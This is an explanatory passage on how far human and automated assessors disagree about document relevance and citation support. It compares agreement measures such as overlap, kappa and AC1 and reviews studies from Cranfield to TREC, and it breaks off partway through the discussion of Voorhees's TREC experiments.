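# Assessor disagreement on relevance and the evaluation of grounded AI answers

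## What do assessors judge, and how is their agreement measured?

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that deals with finding documents to meet a person's need for information, as web search engines do. To learn which of two search systems works better, researchers have people read the documents each system returns and label them as relevant or not relevant to the request. These readers are called assessors, and their labels are called relevance judgements. Two assessors given the same request and document often choose different labels. Researchers have known this since the 1960s, and much of the field's work on evaluation has tried to determine how much harm the disagreement does.

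Assessors also disagree when they evaluate AI systems that answer questions in prose and cite sources. They must judge whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it, and people differ on this, as do the language models that now do much of the judging. These judgements are used to rank systems, to report what share of a system's citations fail, and to decide whether a particular claim deserves trust. Disagreement that leaves a ranking unchanged can still make the decision about a single claim unreliable, so it matters which kind of agreement a study has measured.

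### Test collections

The textbook chapter *Evaluation* repeats Cleverdon's 1966 list of six things one can measure about a retrieval system. Four are fairly easy to establish: how much relevant material the system holds, how long an answer takes, what form the answer takes, and how much effort it requires from the user. The other two are precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. Computing either one requires first deciding what is relevant, and the chapter calls relevance "a subjective notion".

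A test collection lets researchers make those decisions once and reuse them for every system they compare. Slides by NIST, the US standards institute, list its parts as a set of documents, a set of questions and the relevance judgements. NIST also runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation in which research groups try their systems on the same material. Most of the well-known collections come from TREC.

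Building a collection starts with the documents and the topics. A topic is one information need. In the classic TREC format, it has a short title and a narrative, which describes what counts as relevant. The participating groups run their systems on every topic and submit ranked lists of documents; one system's output for all the topics is a run. Assessors then judge documents for relevance. In the early experiments at Cranfield, which gave this style of evaluation its name, the collection was small enough for people to judge every document against every question. Nobody can do that with millions of documents, so the organisers use pooling. They merge the top *k* documents from each run, remove the duplicates, and give only this pool to the assessors. The textbook section *Assessing relevance* adds that a pool may also include documents that expert searchers found by hand.

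Documents outside the pool count as not relevant, although no one has judged them. A later system therefore gets no credit for finding relevant documents that no earlier run returned. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) note in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* that this possible advantage for the systems in the pool was one of the early worries about the method.

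Usually a single assessor judges the whole pool for a topic. Parry and colleagues give cost as the main reason. The label on a document therefore records how one person read the topic and the document on one occasion, but everyone who later uses the collection treats it as the answer. The NIST slides list this among the assumptions of the Cranfield tradition: one set of judgements represents the whole population of users. Other assumptions on the list are hardly more realistic, such as that all relevant documents are equally desirable.

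Evaluators then use the labels to compute scores. They usually compute precision over the first few ranks, such as the top ten. Average precision takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document in the list and averages these values over all the relevant documents, so a list whose only two relevant documents are at ranks 1 and 3 scores (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) works with graded labels. It divides each document's grade by a factor that grows with the rank, adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order. A run gets one score per topic, and runs are ranked by their overall score, which is the mean over topics.

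### Grounded answers

A grounded answer is an AI answer written from retrieved sources, usually with citations to them. Most such answers come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for passages that fit the question and puts them into the prompt of a language model, which writes the answer from them. TREC has had a track for these systems since 2024. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the track's second year, when participants received 105 topics of two or three sentences each and had to return answers of at most 400 words, with every sentence linked to the passages that supposedly support it.

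The organisers produced the topics with an automated process that turned clusters of related search queries into short requests, written as if by a person with a research need. One topic covers the impact of sports on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes. Assessors made two different judgements. The first was the traditional one of whether a passage is relevant to the topic. They graded each passage from 0 to 4 by how many parts of the topic it covers. A passage that describes sport as a reflection of society's values covered one part and got a 2. Another, on college scholarships, racial integration and big business in sport, covered about four parts and got a 4.

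The other judgement is citation support, which is whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supports the sentence that cites it. Upadhyay and colleagues again use the scholarship passage as their example. One answer sentence cites it for the claim that COVID-19 disrupted training and sponsorships. The passage contains nothing about this, so the label is "no support". The same passage partly supports a sentence on Jackie Robinson and the persistence of racial inequality, and fully supports a general sentence about the many sides of sport's impact.

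A passage can have the highest relevance grade and still not support a sentence that cites it. A passage can also fully support a sentence that is of no use to the person who asked. An assessor judging relevance compares a document with someone's need, which the assessor has to imagine from a few lines of text, whereas an assessor judging support compares a sentence with a passage and can read both. This might make support easier to agree on, but that needs evidence.

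Evaluators also use support labels to score whole systems. The TREC track counts full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0, and averages these values over the citations in the answer. Elsewhere the usual measure is the unsupported-citation rate, the share of a system's citations that a judge marks as unsupported. The judge may be automated, meaning that a language model or another trained model assigns the labels in place of an assessor.

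### Agreement on single labels

Suppose two assessors, A and B, judge the same 100 documents for one topic. A marks 30 as relevant and B marks 25, including 18 that both mark. That leaves 12 marked only by A, 7 marked only by B, and 63 marked by neither.

| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| A: not relevant | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

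Raw agreement is the share of documents on which the labels match:

raw agreement = (both relevant + both not relevant) / all documents = (18 + 63) / 100 = 81%

Overlap, the traditional measure in information retrieval, leaves out the 63 documents that neither assessor wanted:

overlap = both relevant / relevant to at least one = 18 / (18 + 12 + 7) = 0.49

The same two people therefore agree on four documents in five by raw agreement, but on just under half by overlap. Real assessors tend to agree less than this invented pair; in the four studies that Parry and colleagues compared, overlap never reached 0.5. Outside information retrieval, overlap is called the Jaccard coefficient. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) report in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that an older obstetrics paper called it "the proportion of agreement", a name many people use for raw agreement, so comparing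 numbers from different papers requires checking the formulas first.

Some of the 81% agreement could be due to chance, and Cohen's kappa is meant to remove that part. A labels 30% of the documents "relevant" and B labels 25%. If they assigned labels independently at those rates, both would say "relevant" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the documents and "not relevant" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, so they would agree on 60% by chance.

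kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.81 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.53

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for agreement below chance. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest interpreting it through the disagreements, which is often easier. Here A and B disagree on 19% of the documents, a little under half of the 40% expected by chance. A variant called Scott's pi first averages the two assessors' label frequencies. *Assessing relevance* presents this variant as kappa, and in this example the choice makes almost no difference.

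An agreement score of 0.53 falls short of the rule of thumb in *Assessing relevance*, which treats anything below 0.67 as a dubious basis for an evaluation. On the better-known scale by Landis and Koch, reproduced in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, 0.53 is "moderate" and agreement already counts as "substantial" from 0.61. Landis and Koch admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary, so these labels add very little to the number itself.

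### When one label is rare

In the first example, relevant documents were common enough for all the measures to give sensible results. Bad citations are usually much rarer. Suppose two judges check the same 100 citations from an AI system's answers, and each flags 10 as unsupported. If they agree on 3 of those flags, each judge has flagged 7 citations that the other passed, and both have passed the remaining 83.

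Raw agreement is (3 + 83) / 100 = 86%, higher than before. But somebody who wants to do something about the bad citations has 17 suspects, and the judges agree on three of them. Flag-specific agreement brings this out, because it leaves the 83 joint passes aside:

flag-specific agreement = 2 × flagged by both / (flags by A + flags by B) = 6 / 20 = 0.30

If we pick a flag at random from the two judges' lists, there is a 30% chance that the other judge raised it too. Shared flags count twice because they appear on both lists. Plain overlap would be 3/17, or 0.18. Either figure can be converted into the other (overlap is *f* / (2 − *f*), where *f* is the flag-specific agreement), so they always rise and fall together. The formula has been reinvented many times and is also called Dice, Sørensen and F1. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of agreement statistics, stresses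 that joint negatives play no part in it. This is an advantage when the aim is to find bad citations.

The same calculation for the citations that pass gives 2 × 83 / 180 = 0.92. Vanbelle and colleagues show that raw agreement is the average of the two figures, weighted by how often the judges use each label. Here the weights are 10% for flags and 90% for passes, so flags have little effect on the total. Raw agreement can therefore be 86% even when the judges agree poorly on flags, which are the cases that matter.

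Kappa is only 0.22 because the raw agreement of 86% is not far above what chance would produce. Two judges who each flag a tenth of the citations would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time by chance. If each had flagged half of the citations, with the same raw agreement, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72.

Many researchers object to this dependence on label frequencies. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* explains the problem, known as "the Kappa paradox", with the example of a rare illness, where raters agree on nearly every patient but kappa is still low. An extreme case occurs in *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for building and scoring retrieval-augmented systems. Two people judged whether retrieved text supported each of 30 statements. One said yes every time and the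 other said yes 29 times, so they agreed on 29 of the 30 statements, but their kappa is exactly zero.

The usual alternative is AC1, a coefficient by the statistician Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the two judges flag. It assumes that judges guess on only some items and know the answer for the others. If most citations are plainly fine, then agreement about them is not due to chance, and kappa subtracts far too much of it as chance. In the example, the chance term drops from 0.82 to 0.18 and AC1 is 0.83. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, recommends AC1 because it stays in line with the percentage of agreement. Four pairs of raters in that study agreed on 88% to 100% of their diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Kappa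 ranged from 0.57 to 1 and AC1 from 0.76 to 1. Clinicians who see 88% agreement will feel that the higher figure describes it better.

However, staying close to raw agreement is a doubtful advantage if raw agreement misled people in the first place. In the table, the two judges each flag 10 items out of 100, and only the number of flags they share changes.

| Shared flags | Raw agreement | Flag-specific agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
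|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| 1 (the chance level) | 82% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If two judges each flag 10% of citations but never flag the same one, their AC1 is still 0.76. Vach and Gerke (2023) work through this case in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They trace the result to AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), which is the probability that two independent raters disagree. That probability shrinks as one label becomes more dominant, so for a fixed raw agreement, AC1 rises as chance agreement becomes more likely. They also object to describing AC1 values with the Landis and Koch categories, as many papers do, because AC1 tends to be much higher than kappa.

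Algebra supports them. Two judges who each flag 10 of 100 citations at random will share one on average, for a flag-specific agreement of 0.10. Correcting the observed 0.30 for that chance level gives (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.22, which equals kappa. The two values match for any table of two judges and two labels. A low kappa with a high raw agreement therefore means that the judges share few of the rare labels, not that kappa has malfunctioned. The critics are right about cases like the 30 statements, where kappa depends on a single label and is weak evidence.

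Rehman and colleagues also report results that show what the coefficients can detect. On 175 statements from another set of answers, the two people agreed with each other 95% of the time, and an automated judge agreed with them 93% of the time on average. AC1 is similar for the people (0.95) and the automated judge (0.93), but kappa is 0.62 for the people and −0.01 for the automated judge. The two people largely found the same unsupported statements, while the automated judge found different ones, and this difference is not apparent from AC1 alone.

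The second worked example is also realistic. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, had three automated judges check the same 300 cited sentences from AI answers to scientific questions. ("Citation faithfulness" here means citation support; other researchers use the phrase for whether the model relied on the source it cites.) Raw agreement between pairs of judges was 0.83 to 0.92 and AC1 was 0.78 to 0.91, but kappa was 0.22 to 0.26 and flag-specific agreement was 0.27 to 0.30. For the pair with the highest raw agreement, the published percentages imply that one judge flagged 13 sentences and the other 20, with five flagged by both. Because there are so few flags, the estimate of that pair's flag-specific agreement is rough, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.50.

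Flag-specific agreement also has a weakness, because a low value may mean either that two judges find different things wrong or only that one of them is much stricter. In the same data, one of the three judges was far stricter than the others and flagged about 53 of the 300 sentences, while the most lenient judge flagged 13. The strict judge flagged nine of those 13, yet the pair's flag-specific agreement is only 0.27. Even if the strict judge had flagged all 13, the figure could not have exceeded 0.39. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires the number of flags from each judge as well as the coefficient.

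### Agreement on rankings

All the measures so far compare single labels; they work at the item level. Someone who wants to know which system is best needs agreement at the run level, that is, on the scores or the order of whole systems. The standard measure for the order is Kendall's tau. Score all the systems with A's labels and rank them, do the same with B's labels, and go through every pair of systems to see whether it stands in the same order in both rankings:

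tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose five systems rank P, Q, R, S, T under A's labels and P, R, Q, S, T under B's. Of the ten pairs of systems, nine are in the same order in both rankings and one, Q and R, is reversed, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones.

Swapping the best two systems lowers tau by as much as swapping the worst two, though anyone choosing a system cares far more about the top. When there are many systems, many pairs can be in the opposite order even if tau is high. The TREC 2025 track received 46 retrieval runs, which make 1,035 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 would still leave about 52 pairs in the opposite order.

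Agreement at the item level does not determine agreement at the run level. Suppose systems P and Q return ten documents each, with none in common. Assessor A labels 8 of P's documents and 5 of Q's as relevant. Assessor B rejects four of the documents that A accepted. If two of the four are P's and two are Q's, P's precision falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and Q's from 0.5 to 0.3, so P stays ahead. If all four are P's, its precision falls to 0.4 and Q takes the lead. Raw agreement is 80% and overlap is 0.69 in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the disagreements are spread evenly across the systems or concentrated on one, which no item-level coefficient measures.

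Upadhyay and colleagues compared human relevance labels with those of automated judges by calculating tau in three ways: on each run's score over all the shared topics, separately for each topic and then averaged, and over all combinations of topic and run at once. The automated labels came close to the human ones for whole runs, but the results were much more scattered for single topics, as expected if part of the disagreement is noise that evens out over many topics. A reported tau is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these calculations produced it.

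An unsupported-citation rate also describes a whole system, but it can vary between judges even when the ranking stays the same. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, had two automated judges check 2,000 claims. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%. The judges flagged 8.7% of the claims in common, and at least one judge flagged 31.1%, so their overlap was 0.28. Claims about finance still had the highest rate with both judges, at 37.5% and 13.5%. The two judges in the worked example both reported a rate of 10% but had only three flags in common.

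## How often do people disagree about relevance, and why?

The first attempt to compare two retrieval systems on the same questions failed because the two sides disagreed about which documents were relevant. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, recounts the test from a 1956 article by Gull. Two organisations with rival indexing methods each indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for 98 requests and judged the results. One found 2,200 relevant documents and the other 1,998, but these were largely different documents. After reviewing each other's results and accepting some of them, they still agreed on only 30.9%, and the test went no further. Saracevic thinks later experimenters learned from this never to use more than one judge per question. Using a single judge avoids such disputes, but it doesn't show how much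 the labels depend on who gave them.

### Measured levels, 1968 to 2010

Lesk and Salton measured this disagreement in 1968. Eight people, students or librarians, wrote 48 queries for a collection of 1,268 abstracts in library and information science and judged the abstracts against their own queries. Each then judged the abstracts against six of the other people's queries. The overlap between the query writer's judgments and the second person's was 0.30.

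Burgin's 1992 study used 1,239 documents on cystic fibrosis and 100 queries. The four sets of relevance judgements came from the person who wrote the query, nine other researchers, four postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Parry and colleagues list the overlap as 0.49, whereas Saracevic gives 40%. The two figures may reflect different ways of combining the four sets, because overlap shrinks as more judges have to agree.

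The best-known figures come from Voorhees's 2000 paper *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, which extends work from 1998. For 49 topics from the fourth TREC, the person who wrote each topic judged the pool of documents. Two other TREC assessors then judged a sample with at most 200 documents that the topic's writer had called relevant and 200 that the writer had rejected. NIST counts 14 assessors in all. The overlap was 0.42 to 0.49 for pairs of assessors and 0.30 for all three. In a second study, people at the University of Waterloo judged more than 13,000 documents for 50 topics from the sixth TREC, and their overlap with the official assessors was 0.33. Parry and colleagues summarise these results as an overlap of 0.36.

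Even the pairwise figures are probably too high. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reports that the TREC-4 sample included 91% of the documents that the topic's author had accepted but only 14% of those the author had rejected. The sample therefore missed most of the documents that only a second assessor would accept. Extrapolating to the whole pool lowers the two overlaps with the topic's author from 0.42 and 0.49 to about 0.30 and 0.35.

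Lawyers agree no more than other assessors do, although they have more at stake. In US litigation and government investigations, companies must hand over the documents that are relevant to a request. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) used the review that preceded Verizon's takeover of MCI, in which 225 lawyers read about 1.6 million items in four months, working sixteen hours a day, seven days a week. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each went through the same random sample of 5,000 documents without seeing the original labels. Team A marked 1,209 documents relevant and Team B marked 1,438. Of the 2,067 documents that at least one team marked relevant, both teams marked only 580, an overlap of 0.28. Raw agreement was 70% and kappa was 0.24. The original lawyers had marked only 488 documents in the sample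 relevant, and their overlap with either team was about 0.16.

These studies differ in their material, their judges and sometimes their formulas, so small differences between their results mean little. An overlap between 0.3 and 0.5 is normal for two people judging the same documents, but it can be much lower, as in the legal review.

### Different readings and different thresholds

Nobody knows how much of the disagreement each cause accounts for. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* says so explicitly about inattention, different conceptions of relevance and different thresholds. The literature does provide evidence that each of several causes exists, and in some cases a rough idea of its size.

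Assessors sometimes disagree because they interpret the request differently. Parry and colleagues had retrieval researchers re-label a modern collection whose topics are bare search queries, and asked them to write down what they took each query to mean. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one assessor imagined someone whose brother or sister has cerebral palsy and who wants to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and only wanted the types of dysarthria linked to the condition. Almost nothing in the pool was relevant under that interpretation. Agreement on this query was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.06. Both interpretations are sensible, and reading the passages more carefully would not have resolved the disagreement.

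Assessors can also interpret a query the same way but set different thresholds for relevance. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both assessors wanted the distance or travel time from the airport to the city, and they had similar ideas of a perfect answer. But one accepted passages that only said the airport is near Paris, and the other rejected most of them. Kappa was 0.08, barely higher than for the medical query.

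Legal reviewers deliberately vary how broadly they define relevance. The senior lawyers who advised TREC's legal track, quoted by Roitblat and colleagues, say the definition depends on the opponent, the risk in handing a document over and the stage of the case. A lawyer who fears sanctions for withholding something will count more documents as relevant.

Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement. In the sample, the original Verizon reviewers accepted 488 documents and Team A accepted 1,209. Even if Team A had accepted all 488, the overlap would have been only 488 / 1,209 = 0.40. The actual overlap was 0.16, because Team A rejected half of the 488. Strictness explains even less of the disagreement between the two new teams. Their lists were similar in length and could have overlapped by 0.84, but the actual overlap was 0.28, so these teams disagreed mainly about which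 documents to accept.

Roitblat and colleagues separate the two effects with d′, a measure from signal detection theory. It compares how often a reviewer accepts documents that the standard counts as relevant with how often the reviewer accepts the others, and it does not depend on the reviewer's general willingness to accept documents. A value of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell relevant documents from the others. With the original review as the standard, the published counts give 0.76 for Team A and 0.74 for Team B. Team B accepted more documents but reproduced the lawyers' distinctions about as well as Team A did.

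### More grades on the scale

Graded labels give assessors more chances to differ. Parry and colleagues compared the original and new labels on the collection's four grades, then again after merging the grades into two. Overlap between the two sets of labels was 0.45 to 0.48 with two grades and 0.11 to 0.19 with four. They compute overlap over all judgements, so these figures are not directly comparable with the older ones. Kappa also fell, from about 0.3 with two grades to between 0.11 and 0.19 with four. In an early trial, the assessors had trouble saying what separates a relevant text from a highly relevant one.

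Most of the extra disagreement is between neighbouring grades. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (2011), Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson looked at pairs of near-identical web pages that had received different labels on a scale of not relevant, partially relevant and highly relevant. In their two web collections, 82% and 72% of these conflicts were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant". About 7% were between "not relevant" and "highly relevant".

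The border between "not relevant" and "partially relevant" is also where TREC's standard binary label is lenient. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin explain in *Relatively Relevant* (2010) that assessors must accept a document if it contains any information they would use in writing a report on the topic. In a 2002 study that Saracevic summarises, Sormunen had nine master's students re-judge 5,271 TREC documents on four grades. The students rejected 25% of the documents that TREC had called relevant and called another 36% only marginally relevant. They accepted just 1% of the documents that TREC had rejected. If careless labelling were the main cause, one would expect more reversals in both directions, though a small share of a very large group of rejected documents can still be a considerable number.

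### Expertise and conditions of judging

Two large experiments in 1967 tried to find out what makes judges agree. Cuadra and Katter grouped the possible influences under the document, the statement of the request, the conditions of judging, the rating scale and the person judging. They had 230 psychology students, from seniors to graduates, rate nine journal abstracts against eight short statements of an information need. The correlations between judges in four groups, from least to most experienced, were 0.41, 0.41, 0.49 and 0.44. Experience seems to have helped a little, but agreement did not rise steadily with it.

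Rees and Schultz compared people with different jobs. Their 153 judges assessed 16 documents for a real research project on diabetes, at each of three stages of the research. Agreement within the groups was:

| Group | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Medical experts doing research | 58% |
| Medical experts not doing research | 56% |
| Scientists | 55% |
| Residents | 51% |
| Medical students | 50% |
| Medical librarians who did searches | 44% |
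| Medical librarians who did not | 40% |

Subject knowledge mattered more here than search experience, but the groups differed by at most 18 points, and even the best group disagreed on two judgements in five. Saracevic concludes more boldly that high expertise and laboratory conditions can raise overlap to 80% or more, and that it "drops dramatically" with low expertise. He also warns that the studies used no common measures and that readers should treat his generalisations as hypotheses. The two 1967 experiments support his claim that overlap rises with expertise, but they give weaker support for an effect as large as he describes.

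The person who has the information need has a different kind of expertise. Janes (1994) gave 48 students and librarians documents that the original users had already judged for two topics. Their labels agreed with the users' 57% of the time for one topic and 72% for the other. Al Harbi (2016) calls people who judge topics they did not write secondary assessors, and notes that they disagree with one another. In most TREC collections the assessor wrote the topic, so researchers who later re-label such a collection are partly testing how well strangers can guess what the author wanted.

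### Disagreeing with oneself

To test whether assessors also disagree with themselves, Scholer and colleagues used the many near-identical documents in the TREC collections, such as mirrored web pages and repeated news reports. One assessor usually judged all the documents for a topic, so two different labels on such a pair mean that the assessor was inconsistent. The researchers looked for pairs with almost the same word content (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9). In the samples they read, about 3% of pairs were not duplicates. They counted only pairs in which the assessor had judged at least one copy relevant.

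TREC files also keep the documents in the order the assessors saw them, so the researchers could count how many documents came between the two copies.

| Collection | Pairs with conflicting labels | Documents between copies, conflicting labels | Documents between copies, same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-1 to 3, news | 15% | 79 | 64 |
| TREC-6, news | 16% | 133 | 32 |
| TREC-7 and 8, news | 19% | 83 | 61 |
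| wt10g, web | 17% | 457 | 207 |
| gov2, web | 19% | 213 | 131 |

These percentages are for binary labels, and with three grades they rise to 19% for wt10g and 24% for gov2. In roughly a quarter of the web topics with enough duplicates to test, assessors contradicted themselves on 36% to 79% of the pairs, more often than chance variation between topics would explain.

The share of consistent pairs is calculated in the same way as overlap, because pairs with two rejections are left out. Assessors agree with themselves at 0.81 to 0.85 on this measure, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for two different people. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that momentary inconsistency explains only part of the disagreement between people. Scholer and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on inconsistency, since assessors have no reason to be more consistent on documents that are merely similar.

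People seem to agree with their own earlier judgments less over longer periods. In an experiment by Resnick and Savage (1964), which Saracevic calls the first recorded experiment on consistency, 46 technical professionals marked which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, and did it again a month later. Those who saw only citations agreed with their earlier judgments 70% of the time, compared with 63% for titles, 61% for abstracts and 54% for full documents. Oddly, the full text gave the worst result, but each version went to a different group of about a dozen people, so the order may be due to chance. The participants' interests may also have changed during the month.

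The distances in the table help explain why assessors contradict themselves. Sanderson and colleagues reasoned in 2010 that if conflicting labels were only occasional slips, they would be as common on copies seen close together as on copies seen far apart. In the three collections they tested, copies with conflicting labels were further apart than copies with consistent ones (455 documents against 207 in wt10g, for example). They concluded that an assessor's idea of relevance shifts as the work goes on. The 2011 figures show a difference in the same direction in all five collections, although it is statistically significant only for TREC-6 and the two web collections. In wt10g, however, copies labelled "not relevant" once and "highly relevant" once were hardly further apart than consistent ones (221 documents against 207), so these contradictions may well be slips.

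What an assessor has just seen also matters. Scholer and colleagues found that assessors were more consistent when they had met similar documents between the two copies, which presumably reminded them of their earlier decision. They also found that judgments had inertia. In gov2, assessors changed the second copy's label to relevant 3% of the time overall, but 8% of the time when they had judged the document just before it relevant. The order of presentation may partly explain these inconsistencies, because TREC assessors read documents in order of identification number, which scatters the copies. For TREC-6, the University of Waterloo team judged ranked search results, in which similar documents tend to appear together. Only 8% of their duplicate pairs had conflicting labels, half the official rate. Longer topic descriptions made less difference. The first 100 TREC topics averaged 60 words,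 two or three times the later length, and 13% of their duplicate pairs still had conflicting labels.

### Error or legitimate difference?

Researchers disagree about whether differing labels mean that some assessors are wrong. Some hold that a document either meets the topic or does not, and that an assessor's label is an imperfect measurement of that fact. Others hold that people with different needs can label the same document differently and all be right.

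Scholer and colleagues take the first view. They call conflicting labels on duplicates errors, and suggest planting duplicates in future collections to catch them and perhaps dropping the topics with the worst record. This view is most natural in legal review, where somebody has the authority to say what is relevant. In TREC's 2008 legal track, participating teams could appeal an assessor's label to a "topic authority", who acted as the senior lawyer on the case. Roitblat and colleagues report that the teams appealed 966 of 13,339 labels and won about 80% of the appeals. Grossman and Cormack later re-analysed appeals from the track and concluded that assessors made most of their errors by plainly failing to follow the instructions. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* objects that teams appealed only where they thought the assessor was plainly wrong. The successful appeals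 cover about 6% of all the labels, and they are weak evidence about the rest. And when Barnett and Godjevac compared seven groups of reviewers on one legal dataset, they could not identify any group as unequivocally the best.

Most researchers in information retrieval accept the second view, at least in principle. Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, describe relevance as "inherently subjective" and dependent on many features of the person's situation. Saracevic (2007) describes a study by Smithson of 22 graduate students, each writing a report over a semester. Of the documents they had found relevant at the start, 82% were still relevant to them at the end. By then the students knew more about their subject and needed different things, so it would be strange to call the other 18% errors.

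The duplicate studies show how hard it is to tell the two views apart. In 2010 the three researchers wrote that the changes were "not due to random error" and reflected a shifting conception of relevance. A year later, they treated the same phenomenon as assessor error. Both descriptions have some merit. An assessor who becomes stricter after 200 documents may have understood the topic better, but the finished collection still contains labels based on two standards. Even if each decision was reasonable, that is a defect for anyone who uses the labels as a single set, because a system that happens to return the early documents benefits from the more lenient standard.

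Voorhees used the overlaps she measured to put the practical upper bound on retrieval at 65% precision and 65% recall, "since that is the level at which humans agree with one another". Cormack and Grossman (2017) reply that systems for legal review do considerably better in published tests. Both can be right, because a person guessing at a stranger's wishes may get no further than 65%, while a system that keeps learning from one reviewer's labels can match that reviewer's judgments much more closely. Cormack and Grossman still warn against modelling human assessment as absolute truth, even for systems that try to find every relevant document.

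The two views recommend opposite things when several people have labelled the same documents. If labels are noisy measurements of one truth, combining them removes noise. Suppose three assessors each give the true label 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is then right more often than any of them:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The gain from majority voting depends on assessors making their mistakes independently. If three assessors misread a vague topic in the same way, the vote won't correct the error. Inertia can also lead them to make similar mistakes if they all read the documents in the same order.

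If the labels reflect different needs, a vote can produce a set that suits no one. Suppose three people judge documents X, Y and Z. The first wants X and Y, the second Y and Z, and the third X and Z. Every document gets two votes out of three, so the merged set contains all three, although each person considers one of them useless. Requiring unanimity would leave the set empty. The choice of rule also matters with real labels. In TREC-4, where the three-way overlap was 0.30, the documents that at least one assessor accepted outnumbered those that all three accepted by more than three to one. On this view, it is better to keep the sets separate, score the systems with each and report how much the scores vary. *Don’t Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) mentions a confidence interval estimated from many sets of judgements as one possible way to do this.

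Adjudication is a third way of merging, and it makes sense when one person's view counts for more than the others'. In the Verizon study, a senior litigator at the company, who also co-wrote the paper, ruled on the 1,487 documents on which the two teams disagreed. He sided with Team A 796 times and with Team B 691 times, and accepted only 375 of the documents as relevant. Raw agreement with the original review rose to 80%, from 76% and 72% for the separate teams, mostly because the merged list was shorter. Its overlap with the original lawyers' list was still only 0.18.

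## Why do rankings of search systems usually survive the disagreement?

To compare search systems, researchers only need the systems to come out in the same order, whoever supplied the labels. This can happen even when two assessors share less than half of their relevant documents. To test whether it does, researchers keep each system's results, replace one assessor's labels with another's, recompute the scores and check whether the order changes. In 2008 Saracevic found only seven studies with data on this question, although hundreds of retrieval tests depended on the answer.

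### The early experiments

The first of these tests used SMART, Salton's experimental retrieval system. In *Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation*, Lesk and Salton (1968) had labels from two people for each of 48 queries. They merged these into two more sets, one with every document that either person had accepted and one with only those that both had accepted. They scored three retrieval techniques with each of the four sets. The two people's labels overlapped by only 0.30, but the techniques ranked in the same order with all four sets.

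Lesk and Salton also reported that average recall and precision hardly varied with the labels, and suggested that these measures might be valid for many different classes of users. Eight students and librarians are a small sample for such a broad conclusion. Three techniques are also very few for a test of rankings, since a random order of three would match the original one time in six.

Cleverdon's second Cranfield test compared index languages, the vocabularies that indexers use to describe documents. Single words taken from the documents themselves gave the best results. Hardly anyone had expected this, and critics such as Swanson argued that the way the relevance judgements were obtained had influenced the results. For *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests*, Cleverdon (1970) therefore had three aerodynamics experts judge the documents for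 42 questions again, and ranked 19 index languages by each expert's labels. The correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.921, and the single-word languages still performed best.

In 1979 Kazhdan compared seven ways of representing documents in electrical engineering, using 60 queries. One set of labels came from a single expert and the other from a group of thirty. Saracevic reports that the seven ranked in the same order under both sets of labels, with one exception.

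In a 1992 study, Burgin scored six ways of representing the documents in the cystic fibrosis collection, using each of its four sets of relevance judgements. Averaged over all 100 queries, the results did not differ noticeably between the four sets, and the six representations kept their order. There were many noticeable differences for individual queries, so the stability of the averages could not be relied on for a single query.

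### Voorhees's experiments at TREC

Voorhees could test the question on a larger scale because TREC had runs from many research groups. Her study of the fourth TREC (TREC-4) included 33 runs, and her study of the sixth included 74. Each TREC-4 topic had labels from three assessors. The comparison covered 48 topics, according to *Experiment*, a NIST slide about the study.

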